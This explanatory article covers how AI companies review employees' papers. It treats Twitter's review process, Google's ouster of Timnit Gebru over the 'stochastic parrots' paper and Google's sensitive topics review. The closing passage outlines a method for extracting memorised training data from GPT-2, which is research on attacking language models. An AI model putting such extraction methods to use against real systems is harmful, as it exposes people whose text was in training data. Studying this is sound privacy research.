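# Corporate internal review of AI ethics and safety papers

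## How companies review their researchers' papers

Publication review is a company's check of an employee's paper before the employee may submit it to a journal or conference, or release it outside the company in any other form. It is important in artificial intelligence because the companies that build and sell AI systems also employ many of the people who study how those systems fail or do harm. In 2020, Jeff Dean, a senior vice president at Google, said the company produced more than 200 papers a year on developing AI responsibly, according to *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), a Reuters report in Business Recorder. Some of those papers examine products that Google sells.

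Researchers who want to study the same questions outside these companies often depend on philanthropic grants, which provide money from a foundation or donor for a fixed term. Donors have views and interests too, but they constrain research at different points than employers do.

### One paper's route through Twitter

The supplement to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually full account of how Twitter reviewed the paper before it left the company. The study used an experiment that only Twitter could run. When the company began ranking users' timelines by algorithm in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts on the old chronological feed. The researchers compared that group with a sample of accounts on the ranked feed and found that the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

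The authors had the idea in November 2019 and wrote down their hypotheses in a private document. They report that nobody else chose the hypotheses or the methods. In December they put the project through their research group's process for allocating staff time. Twitter judged the work high-impact and gave them the time. This was the company's first decision about the paper, made before there was a draft.

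Colleagues then prompted two changes to the study, either of which a good outside reviewer might have requested. The public policy team objected that looking only at the United States and the United Kingdom gave a skewed picture of a global service, so the authors added every country for which they had enough data. Several teams also distrusted the study's single set of media bias ratings, so the authors licensed a second.

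Formal review of the manuscript began on 27 August 2020. Four departments had to approve it:

- Public policy staff considered the paper's likely effect on policy.
- Investor relations checked that it released no information that securities rules required Twitter to hold back.
- Intellectual property lawyers looked for company secrets and for third-party data used outside its licence.
- Communications staff checked terminology and planned any publicity; changing the interpretation of the findings lay outside their brief.

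Two technical reviewers, usually employees the authors nominate, commented on rigour and presentation. Twitter also completed a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to the people whose data the study used. No university-style ethics board took part, because the control group existed for business purposes and the legal and privacy teams had reviewed it as ordinary business. On 25 September, 29 days after the review began, the authors showed the manuscript to a journal editor, and only then could outside peer review start.

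None of the internal reviewers asked for a change. However, this account comes from Twitter's employees and a paid consultant, in a document that Twitter allowed to be published, so it is good evidence of the review stages but weaker evidence of how freely papers usually pass through them.

Other companies arrange the stages differently. Facebook (2016) required employees to propose a project to a research lead trained in research ethics before starting any research, with a faster track for routine product tests. Google's standard review looks for pitfalls such as the disclosure of trade secrets, according to eight current and former employees cited by Business Recorder, and in 2020 the company added a sensitive topics review for papers on listed subjects. Google's *AI Principles review process* describes another review that covers both new research papers and product ideas. Its reviewers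 weigh benefits against harms and apply precedents from earlier cases, and a council of senior executives makes decisions that might affect several products.

### What can happen to a draft

In the simplest case, reviewers clear a paper for release as written. They may also ask for edits, which range from correcting a product's name to softening a finding, or hold the paper back for a time. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to the Financial Times as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), and its researchers often have to convince several staff members that a paper deserves release.

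A paper can also appear without the company's name or without some of its authors. Business Recorder mentions a 2020 paper that did not credit the Google researchers involved, for reasons Reuters could not establish. The findings still reach the public, but readers don't learn that company researchers contributed to them.

Finally, a company can refuse to let a paper be published. Twitter's process allowed refusal on various grounds, but Huszár and colleagues knew of no case in which the company had refused. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers who expect a refusal may cut the offending passage beforehand or choose another subject. Outsiders cannot distinguish this self-censorship from ordinary clearance.

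### The reasons companies give

Companies have a serious case for review, and much of it would hold even if no paper ever embarrassed them.

The first reason companies review papers is to protect trade secrets. A company pays for research partly to know things its rivals do not, and a careless methods section can reveal them. Papers also have to be checked for patentable inventions before publication. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, reminds its staff that an invention is not novel if the public knows of it before the filing date. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, also worry about losing secrets through outside evaluators, the independent organisations that test their models by agreement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI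 feared that evaluators working inside the companies could carry proprietary information to competitors. A third person said that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

The need to protect user privacy is harder to dispute. Company datasets record what people read, wrote and clicked, and a table or screenshot can expose those people. Meta's *Policy guide* for outside researchers who work with its data allows them to export only results free of personal data and confidential information, and requires Meta to review those results before the researchers share them.

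Companies also review papers for legal reasons. Publicly traded companies must control when they release information that could move their share price. Their lawyers also worry about lawsuits, in which an employee's remark that a product may break the law could count as the company's own admission, even if the employee is a computer scientist with no legal training. These concerns are legitimate, but nearly every harm that an AI system causes has a legal side, so a lawyer can find grounds to object to almost any paper about harm.

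Some research is dangerous to publish regardless of its effect on the company. A paper on how to defeat a safety measure, for example, can help the people the measure was meant to stop. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* offers six recommendations for publishing new work while limiting misuse and accidents. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) quotes the factors Google weighed in such cases, including the scale of the benefits relative to the downsides and the options for mitigation. Supporting this kind of caution does not necessarily mean supporting a departmental veto. The survey *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine learning researchers whether institutions should review risky work before publication, and defined such a review as a discussion that includes the lead and senior authors, lasts at least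 an hour and can change what is published. A company can require a chain of sign-offs without holding such a discussion.

Companies also review papers for accuracy, which is a better reason than critics tend to acknowledge. Engineers inside a company can catch mistakes that an outside reviewer rarely would, such as describing a system that has changed since the researchers tested it, or relying on a log that does not record what its label suggests.

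Companies review papers partly because a company's name on a paper implies that the company stands behind it. Newspapers will report that "Google researchers" found something, and most readers will not separate the researchers from Google. Public bodies review papers for similar reasons. At Jefferson Lab, an American physics laboratory, the director must clear every professional publication, partly to make sure that it reflects well on the laboratory. Under an older clearance policy at the CDC, the American public health agency, staff needed their supervisor's approval and were told to coordinate with communications offices about newsworthy work. So the existence of a review is not evidence of suppression. The main difference at an AI company is that the paper may be about a product the company sells.

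### How this differs from peer review

In peer review, outside specialists assess a paper for a journal or conference, judging whether the work is sound, new and clear. An editor or programme committee picks the reviewers and tries to avoid people with a stake in the result. In publication review, the company decides whether it is willing to release the paper, and at a firm like Twitter most of the people involved in that decision are not responsible for assessing the science.

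Company review and journal review differ even more in what happens after a rejection. Researchers whose paper is rejected by one journal can submit it to another, and can usually post it online in the meantime. Company researchers have no other employer to ask for approval, and they risk their jobs if they publish after a refusal.

Company papers generally go through both internal review and peer review. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), an interview study, recruited people from 12 technology companies on the condition that they publish in the same peer-reviewed venues as academics. But peer reviewers see only the text that the company has cleared. They can test its claims, but they can't tell whether an earlier draft made a further claim or whether a companion study exists.

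### How a philanthropic grant works

A grant begins with a researcher's proposal, which sets out a question, a method, a budget and a schedule. Some foundations publish calls on chosen themes; others invite applications or approach people they already know. Foundation staff, sometimes with outside advisers, decide what to support. The award fixes the sum, the period and the purpose. The money usually goes to the university or non-profit organisation that employs the researcher. The recipient reports on spending and progress, and when the term ends the researcher either applies for renewal or looks for money elsewhere.

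Stony Brook University's *Publishing & Presenting Research* warns its staff that sponsors' award agreements may require them to acknowledge the funding, submit papers for review before publication or protect confidential material. Universities try to keep such terms narrow. Iowa State University's *How to Identify Publication Restrictions* treats a sponsor's right to read a draft for proprietary information as only a review, but a right to approve the paper, or to deliberately delay it beyond 120 days, as a restriction. A project with such a restriction loses the exemption from export controls for open academic research. The model contract described in the Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights* gives a sponsor notice of a paper and 30 days to look for patent problems.

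These rules cover all sponsors, including companies, and a foundation with no products to protect has less reason to ask for such terms. Ordinary company practice would go well beyond the limits in these rules. Twitter's departments had a right of approval, and DeepMind's embargo lasts about 180 days.

### Four points of control

Whoever funds research can constrain it through the choice of topic, the wording of the paper, the timing of its release, and what happens to the researcher afterwards. A company job and a grant can be compared on each of these.

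| Point of control | Company job | Philanthropic grant |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Managers approve projects and assign staff time | The funder picks which proposals to pay for |
| Wording | Reviewers can demand edits as the price of clearance | Seldom touched; some agreements let the funder read a draft |
| Timing of release | Clearance, patent filing or an embargo can hold a paper back | Normally the researcher decides; some agreements set a short review period |
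| Afterwards | Pay, promotion, dismissal, and contract terms that outlast the job | Renewal or its absence, and standing with other funders |

The company can act at all four. A grant-maker acts mostly at the first and the last, but it can still have considerable influence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a funder can shift a whole field without editing any papers, by funding only the scientists whose views already suit it. The paper's examples concern industry money given to academics, but the mechanism requires only a funder with preferences and a varied pool of applicants, and philanthropy has both. Whether grantees also adjust their work in the hope of renewal is a separate question with its own evidence.

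### What outsiders can observe

Companies do not normally publish how many papers their researchers submit for review or how many they refuse, so refusal rates are hard to calculate. A refused paper does not appear in a journal, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that its author generally works under a non-disclosure agreement and needs approval to publish. Projects that managers turn down at the proposal stage leave even less evidence, because nobody wrote a paper.

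Selective publication means that favourable results come out more often than unfavourable ones, which makes the public record misleading even when every paper in it is true. Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a study in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. The critics know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, so an outsider cannot tell whether this was the company's first attempt or only the first to succeed. They suspect the latter, which is reasonable but unconfirmed.

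Leaked correspondence and testimony are the most direct evidence of actual decisions, and can show who asked for which change and why. They come mostly from cases that ended in a dispute, so they establish that something happened but are weak evidence of how often it happens. Contracts show what a company is allowed to do, but not whether it does it.

Publication counts are systematic, but they cannot include papers that were refused in review. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), for example, sorted 80 papers by topic, taking them from the websites of three companies and from papers whose first author listed one of the three as an affiliation. Such a count would probably also miss papers published without the company's name.

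Surveys and interviews can reveal experiences that were never written up in papers, if the right people take part and feel free to talk. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* drew on 25 researchers recruited through direct contacts, company mailing lists and referrals. All of them published, so the sample excluded anyone whom review had stopped from publishing at all. All 12 companies had at least 5,000 employees, which rules out OpenAI and Anthropic because both were smaller in 2023. Some full-time researchers were reluctant to join a later part of the project because they did not want to reveal unpublished work. Economic studies avoid relying on candour by looking at choices, such as how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish, but they cannot identify the papers that went unpublished for lack of that freedom.

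## The dispute over the stochastic parrots paper at Google

In November 2020, Google ordered several of its researchers to withdraw a paper the company had already approved or take their names off it. By the following February, both leaders of Google's Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had left the company. The case is unusually well documented because the main emails became public and two of the authors worked outside Google. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a Wired article, gives the fullest account. It draws on Gebru's recollections and notes, correspondence, and interviews with Google staff, several of them anonymous. Google's side comes mostly from short statements and one long email by Jeff Dean, who led its AI research.

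### What the paper argued

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to interpret or produce language. By October 2019 Google was using one, called BERT, in its search engine, and in June 2020 OpenAI released a larger one, GPT-3, which attracted wide attention. That September, Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethical questions these models raised. Bender had not, and the two decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a doctoral student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of the Ethical AI team. Bender recalled in an interview, Weights & Biases' *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, that the seven of them wrote the paper in about a month to meet a conference deadline of around 8 October.

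*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* surveys earlier research and contains no new experiments. Its title likens a language model to a parrot that repeats words without knowing what they imply. Bender gave a reporter the draft, and MIT Technology Review summarised its arguments in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" took its energy estimates from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and her collaborators. A single training run of one version of BERT produced the equivalent of about 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide, nearly as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco. Training a model with an automated search for the best network design produced 626,155 pounds, roughly what five average American cars emit over their lifetimes. "Stochastic Parrots" added that wealthy organisations get most of the benefit from such models,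 while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest. As the gap between the two estimates shows, a model's footprint depends heavily on how engineers train it, and Dean later complained that the paper left out research on greater efficiency.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that developers had gathered more text from the internet than anyone could document. Without documentation, nobody could properly check the data for abuse and bias, or hold anyone to account for the results. A model trained on it would absorb racist and sexist language, along with subtler distortions. It would also miss new vocabulary from movements such as MeToo and Black Lives Matter, and neglect countries and communities that write little online.

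The authors also warned that readers mistake fluent text for understanding. People can exploit this to spread misinformation, and errors can cause unintended harm. In 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest. The authors also thought that work on larger models drew researchers away from systems that might understand language, or that could do well with smaller, carefully chosen data.

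As published, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) recommended that developers weigh environmental and financial costs first, document their datasets, check a planned system against their research goals and the values of the people it affects, and look for alternatives to ever larger models. Few readers found this shocking. Mitchell had expected the paper to seem boring, and an academic who saw the submitted draft called it "middle of the road", according to Simonite.

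### From approval to the order to retract

Gebru told Google's communications department about the paper and mentioned it to Marian Croak, an engineering executive on one of the company's internal review panels, who asked for a copy. In October, Dean wrote in Gebru's annual review that she should help other teams make language software consistent with Google's AI principles. She replied that she was drafting the paper. Dean answered that the subject was outside his expertise but that he would learn from reading it.

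Accounts differ on when Google approved the paper. Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* reports that Gebru submitted it for internal review on 7 October and received approval a day later. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* summarises a letter in which Google employees who supported her put the first approval in September. They wrote that a subject specialist and Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, gave that approval, and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed the work before it entered PubApprove, Google's publication review system. Gebru told the Los Angeles Times that her manager had approved the paper (*Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity*). Nobody disputes that the authors had an approval when they sent the paper to the conference.

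About six weeks later, Google reversed the decision. At about 2 pm one day in the week before Thanksgiving, a meeting for 4.30 that afternoon appeared on Gebru's calendar, and nobody would tell her its subject. Megan Kacholia, a vice president and Bengio's superior, told her to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors by 27 November, the day after the holiday. Gebru recalled that Kacholia was vague about the objections but attributed them to product leaders and others inside the company.

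Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru without sending it to her. Bengio read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's memory and notes from the time, the document contained no specific edits. The unnamed critics complained that the authors handled topics "casually" and were too pessimistic about the technology. They also claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls the paper described.

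On 27 November, Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply asking how the authors might revise the paper instead of abandoning it. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia asked her to confirm that the authors would withdraw the paper or remove its Google affiliations.

### Gebru's departure

Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday 1 December. In the email to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. She said that if Google refused, she would leave once she'd had time to make sure her team could cope.

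Her other email went to an internal list for women and allies at Google Brain, the AI laboratory that included her team. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the full text. Gebru described the retraction order and the criticisms she was allowed to hear but not to read. She accused the company of silencing marginalised voices and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody in charge was accountable for the results. She suggested they think about what outside pressure could be put on Google.

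Kacholia replied on 2 December that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed. She added that parts of the list email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru, who was travelling, found the message after one of her staff wrote to ask whether she had resigned.

Whether Google fired Gebru remains in dispute. Dean told staff on 3 December that the company had accepted her decision to resign. Gebru and Mitchell replied that she had never offered to resign. Both sides described much the same exchange, in which Gebru set conditions for staying and proposed to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them. Google refused them and ended her employment at once. Vice reported that Bengio knew of no resignation, and that California law treats a worker as fired if the employer dismisses her immediately after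 she gives a future leaving date. That is a journalist's summary of the law, and Gebru had not yet named a date. "Fired" still seems the more natural word, because Google chose when she left and she had asked to stay longer.

### Publication and Mitchell's dismissal

The conference accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's exit, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, which makes the date 11 December. UW News announced that the paper would be presented on 10 March 2021. The published version names four authors: Bender, Gebru, the doctoral student Angelina McMillan-Major, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", evidently a pseudonym for Mitchell. In a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credited three more contributors, the Google researchers Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Google had failed to stop the paper, but most of its researchers'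 names no longer appeared on the author list.

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Sources inside Google told Simonite that she also wrote a script to search her work email for her notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. In January 2021 the company locked her out of its network. It said an account had taken thousands of files and shared them with several outside accounts, as quoted in Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021). On 19 February Google fired her for violating its code of conduct and security policies, and said the files included confidential business documents. Her lawyers said she had lost her job after raising concerns about race and gender equity.

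Google and Mitchell's lawyers disagree mainly about why the company dismissed her. Many companies would discipline an employee who exported thousands of internal files, whatever the circumstances, so her dismissal is much weaker evidence about publication review than the order to retract the paper.

### Dean's reasons and the replies

Dean set out Google's case in his email of 3 December, which he also posted publicly. He wrote that "this particular paper was only shared with a day's notice before its deadline" and that Google required two weeks for such a review. He also wrote that "instead of awaiting reviewer feedback, it was approved for submission and submitted". In their summaries, MIT Technology Review reported the single day, VentureBeat wrote of short notice, and Vice mentioned the two-week rule, but none reported Dean's statement that the paper was approved. Dean did not name who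 approved it, so his email does not show whether the authors broke the rule or an approver waived it.

According to Vice, Gebru's supporters responded by citing internal data showing that most reviews took place right before the deadline and 41% after it. If this is right, Google rarely enforced the two-week rule and Gebru's timing was ordinary. But the figures come from one side of the dispute, and Vice doesn't give the number of papers or the period covered. Google could also have treated papers about its own products more strictly than the average for all its research suggests.

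If the authors gave too little notice, that would explain why reviewers had not finished before the paper went to the conference, but not why the authors could not revise it in November. Supporters pointed out in their letter that the final version was not due for more than a month.

Dean's other complaint was that the authors had ignored relevant research. He said they had discussed the environmental impact of large models but not later work showing much greater efficiency, and had raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. According to O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, Dean said some of the missing work on bias came from Google.

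The draft had 128 references. According to MIT Technology Review, it cited several efforts to reduce the size of models and the computing power they use, and others to measure their bias, which the authors judged insufficient. Measuring bias is different from reducing it, so Dean may have been right that the draft had too little on remedies. Bender said she was open to adding references, which is the usual way to fix a gap in a literature review. Dean's complaint about efficiency concerned one of the paper's eight sections.

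It was also unclear whether Google normally judged papers this way. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean in effect answered such doubts by writing that Google aimed to be as rigorous as peer-reviewed journals, but journals normally send authors their criticisms in writing. Dean wrote that the authors received feedback, and Gebru's supporters wrote that the leadership gave none in writing. Both statements are consistent with Bengio having read the document aloud.

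### Why Google objected

Google made two decisions, to reject the paper in November and to end Gebru's employment in December, and they may have had different causes.

Weak scholarship is a poor explanation for what Google did, though it could explain a demand for revision. Removing the Google names would not have added any missing citations, and managers who wanted a better paper had good reason to give the authors the criticisms in writing. The conference's acceptance also counts moderately against this explanation, because it shows that outside reviewers thought the work good enough to present, but Dean could still have been right about particular omissions.

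Commercial sensitivity fits the November decision better. BERT helped power Google's search engine, and search had brought in $26.3 billion in the most recent quarter, according to Vice. If Gebru's memory and notes are accurate, product leaders were among those who objected, and the critics used their document to defend Google's own uses of the technology, which has little to do with a literature review. One employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, the most powerful parts of the company.

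Several points support the other side. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" drew on publicly available research and criticised OpenAI's GPT-3 as well as Google's BERT. Dean had encouraged Gebru to think about the technology's downsides. Google had also accepted costly advice from her team before. When Microsoft and Amazon were selling face recognition for almost any purpose, the Ethical AI team helped persuade Google to offer a service that recognised only public figures, and only to vetted media customers.

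Older cases suggest that Google's concern may have been more about its reputation than revenue. Managers held up the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning for months while they debated whether Google should publicly discuss discrimination by software. Mitchell's first paper at Google was about detecting smiles equally well across races and genders. She had chosen the topic partly because it was cheerful, but she still had to go through rounds of meetings with lawyers. Both papers came before Gebru joined the company in 2018.

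Conflict over diversity and conduct better explains the speed of Gebru's exit. She had joined the 2018 employee walkout two months after arriving. She and Mitchell had complained to Dean about the treatment of women, and in 2019 she had helped circulate a document accusing senior managers of dismissing such complaints. In the summer of 2020 she got into an argument on a research mailing list after colleagues ignored her warning about racist and sexist output from a new text generator. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was far outside the norm and made some people avoid her. Gebru accepted that the argument had become heated but thought it had done some good.

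Kacholia cited the email to the women's list when she ended Gebru's employment, and Gebru tweeted that it got her fired. But Gebru sent the email more than a week after the order to retract, so it cannot have caused that order. Earlier friction may still have made managers less willing to negotiate. Google told Simonite that managers had withheld details of the criticism partly because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company.

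Some people suspected a rivalry between teams. In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of language models. Two other groups working on responsible AI attended, but nobody invited Gebru's team. Those groups had closer ties to product teams and may have thought the paper intruded on their work. This explanation has the least support because it rests on the guest list of one meeting and the guesses of people Simonite does not name.

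Most likely, managers rejected the paper because of what it implied about Google's products, then removed Gebru quickly because of the emails and the years of friction behind them. The evidence for the first reason is circumstantial and comes largely through Gebru.

### Who made the decisions

Dean wrote in his email that he and "Megan" (Kacholia) ultimately made the decision about the paper, so they took formal responsibility for it. It is still unclear who first objected, who wrote the document that Bengio read aloud, and whether a product executive could have overruled the research managers. Dean had told Gebru in October that the subject was outside his expertise, so he presumably relied on other people's judgement of the literature. Gebru asked for their names as a condition of staying.

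Six months later, Simonite still could not establish exactly who had decided to quash the paper, or why Gebru's resistance led so quickly to a decision to remove her. Reuters could not confirm whether Google had put the paper through its new sensitive topics review.

### What one case can show about a review system

The case shows that Google's review system in 2020 allowed managers to reject a paper even after it had been approved and its authors had submitted it. They could do so based on criticisms from people they would not name, and could refuse to hand over the text of those criticisms. An internationally known co-leader of a research team found no way to appeal. Bender worried at the time that Google's actions could have a chilling effect on AI ethics research.

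One case cannot show how often Google did this. Other Google researchers told Simonite that AI papers quite often raised concerns inside the company, but that authors could usually work through managers' objections. Dean wrote that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her co-authors.

The dispute was also unusually likely to become public. Gebru was already well known, and Bender had a tenured university post, so she could give the draft to a journalist without risking her job. Google could order its own employees off the paper, but it could not order the outside authors to abandon it. If all seven authors had been junior Google employees, the same order might have ended the project without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

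### The response inside and outside Google

Google Walkout for Real Change, the employee group behind the 2018 protest, published a letter on 3 December that condemned "unprecedented research censorship" and demanded a public account of the decision. More than 200 Google employees had signed by that evening, according to WGBH's *Google employees say scientist's ouster was unprecedented research censorship* (2020). By 15 December, over 2,600 employees and 4,300 outside supporters had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's introduction to an interview with Gebru (2020).

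Some computer scientists began refusing to review Google's papers until the company changed its position. The protest was pointed because AI conferences rely on volunteer reviewers and Google contributed more papers to them than any other organisation. VentureBeat did not report how many people refused, so the effect is hard to judge. The organisers of the conference that had accepted the parrots paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company.

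The dispute also damaged trust in research that nobody had accused Google of altering. The blog post *On Google and intellectual freedom* said its writer no longer knew how to interpret work from Google's research division. Readers see only the text that a company has cleared, so one known intervention can make them doubt honest results too. In April 2021, founding editors of a new journal on AI ethics proposed, as a partial remedy, that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how.

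Fortune (2020) reported that the Ethical AI team wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai that it had lost trust in Kacholia and wanted her out of its reporting chain. The team also asked for an apology and for Gebru's reinstatement. Bengio later left for Apple after 14 years working on AI at Google. In March 2021, employees called on Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers, according to VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*. Gebru began raising money for an independent research institute.

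Pichai had promised a review of the departure, and Google announced the outcome in February 2021. Dean wrote that the company should have handled the situation more sensitively and that he was sorry, though The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* notes that he did not apologise to Gebru directly. Google said it would grade executives partly on diversity goals and increase its human resources staff, according to NDTV.

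Dean also promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's research goals and priorities. A Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other internal specialists. Gebru had asked to know who reviewed a paper and why they objected. The change the source described would give more people a say in the review, including the product teams whose objections Gebru believed had stopped her paper.

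## Google's sensitive topics review and the papers it changed

About five months before Google ordered Gebru and her colleagues to withdraw their paper, it added a round of review for papers on listed subjects. Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters disclosed this sensitive topics review on 23 December 2020, in a report that Insurance Journal also carried as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). They had seen internal webpages explaining the policy and had read or heard some of the correspondence between researchers and reviewers. Three current employees told them that the policy began in June.

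### What the policy required

Google asked its researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects. Business Recorder gives only part of a list that ran to dozens of entries, but the range is clear:

- Techniques: analysing faces, detecting sentiment, and recommending or personalising web content.
- Ways of sorting people: by race, gender or political affiliation.
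- Industries: oil, insurance, telecoms, home security and self-driving vehicles.
- Countries and public controversies: China, Iran, Israel, religion and COVID-19.
- Data about where people are.
- Google's own services, if the study looked for bias in them.

One of the internal pages explained that even projects that seemed inoffensive could now "raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Some of the listed topics clearly raise ethical issues. Software that guesses a person's political affiliation from a photograph, for example, could hurt people, so it is sensible to discuss such a project before anyone builds it. A paper about the oil industry seems less likely to hurt people, though it might hurt a company that does business with the industry.

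The entry on Google's own services probably mattered most to researchers who study harm. Employees can examine the data and code behind a search engine or translation tool, while outsiders can only test the finished product. The policy therefore added scrutiny to the kind of study that Google's staff were best placed to do.

The ordinary review covered finished papers, while the new procedure started before the research, so lawyers and publicists could influence the choice of topic as well as the wording.

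Reuters mostly documented late-stage editing. It found that Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. Reuters did not establish that all three went through the sensitive topics procedure from the start, and some of the edits may have come from the ordinary review. Reviewers of either kind could hold up a paper until the authors complied, so the difference mattered little to them.

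Google declined to comment on the report. Its website promised its scientists "substantial" freedom. Four staff researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, said they believed the company was starting to interfere with crucial studies of potential harms. Mitchell said that if Google stopped a paper on grounds that good peer review would not recognise, it had "a serious problem of censorship".

### The paper on recommender systems

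In the summer of 2020, a senior Google manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a soon-to-be-published paper on recommender systems, software that chooses which posts, videos, songs or products to show each user. The manager added that this did not mean they should hide from the real challenges.

In the draft that Reuters saw, the authors raised "concerns" that recommender systems can promote disinformation, produce discriminatory or otherwise unfair results, show people too little variety and lead to political polarisation. In the published paper, according to Business Recorder, they wrote that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". These benefits are the opposites of the first three harms in the draft.

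A further version, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), came out in July 2021 and is less cheerful than that phrase suggests. It presents accuracy, fairness and diversity as goals that earlier researchers wanted designers to adopt, alongside "the reduction of addiction and polarisation". This describes what recommender systems should do without implying that they already do it, and the goal of reducing addiction implies that addiction is a problem.

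The 2021 version also contains direct criticism. It says that a company that switches from optimising for clicks to optimising for time spent in its app may get less clickbait and more addiction. It also says that companies tend to fix problems only after they have spread, and mainly the ones their own designers happen to notice. It associates the most troubling side effects with endlessly scrolling feeds and videos that play automatically. Some of this criticism may have been added or restored after 2020, so readers of the first published version may not have seen it, but it reached the public within about a year.

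A researcher told the reviewers that the authors had "updated to remove all references to Google products". The draft had mentioned YouTube, but the case studies in the 2021 version cover Facebook, Twitter and Spotify, among others, and not YouTube. The authors point out that Facebook had published nothing on the results of a change it made in 2017 and 2018 to encourage "meaningful social interactions", but they don't discuss YouTube's record. One criticism of Google's work remained, though it doesn't name the company. The authors discuss a toxic-comment classifier made by Jigsaw, a Google unit, and warn that such classifiers can misjudge language in ways biased by race and gender.

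Reuters could not determine why the first version did not credit the Google researchers who worked on it. According to a footnote in the 2021 version, earlier versions withheld the names of Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon "by determination of their employer". The footnote does not name the employer, but together with the Reuters report it points to Google. For a year, readers could not tell that two of the people assessing the industry's recommender systems worked for a company that ran one of the largest.

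### The translation paper

The smallest of the three known changes was to a December 2020 paper on software for understanding a foreign language. A source told Reuters that the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to. In the published version, the authors say they used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that part of their method was to "review and fix inaccurate translations".

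Reuters did not name the paper, but it was probably *ParsiNLU* (Khashabi, Cohan and colleagues, 2020), which presents a set of tests of how well software understands Persian. It appeared that month, had three co-authors who worked at Google, and contains the same phrase about inaccurate translations. To build some of the tests, the team ran existing English examples through Google Translate and had Persian speakers correct the output.

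If this is the right paper, readers can still find out how often Google Translate's output was corrected. In the July 2021 version, Khashabi and colleagues report that annotators corrected about 66.4% of the translated items in one set of tests and 65.6% in another. These figures include slight corrections, so they do not mean that two-thirds of the translations were bad. They are still more informative, and less flattering, than a general remark that Google Translate makes mistakes. The figures may not have been in the December version, but Google's reviewers either left them in or did not stop the authors from adding them later.

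According to a footnote on the first page, the authors' views are not attributable to their employer. Such a disclaimer addresses the worry that readers will take a paper for the company's position, and does so more simply than editing the paper would.

### The paper on extracting training data

The third paper had the longest review, which one Google employee called a "long-haul" that took more than 100 email exchanges between researchers and reviewers. A company would also have had the most at stake in this case, because the paper concerned what language models do with other people's text.

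In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested whether GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released publicly, had memorised particular passages from its training text. Many researchers had assumed that large language models do not do this, because the models performed almost as well on new text as on their training text, which suggested that they had learned general patterns. The team generated 200,000 passages from GPT-2 with each of three methods, then ranked them by six measures designed to pick out memorised text. One measure looked for passages that GPT-2 predicted easily but that an ordinary compression program could not shrink much. Such passages have no simple pattern, so GPT-2 most likely predicted them easily because it had seen them before.

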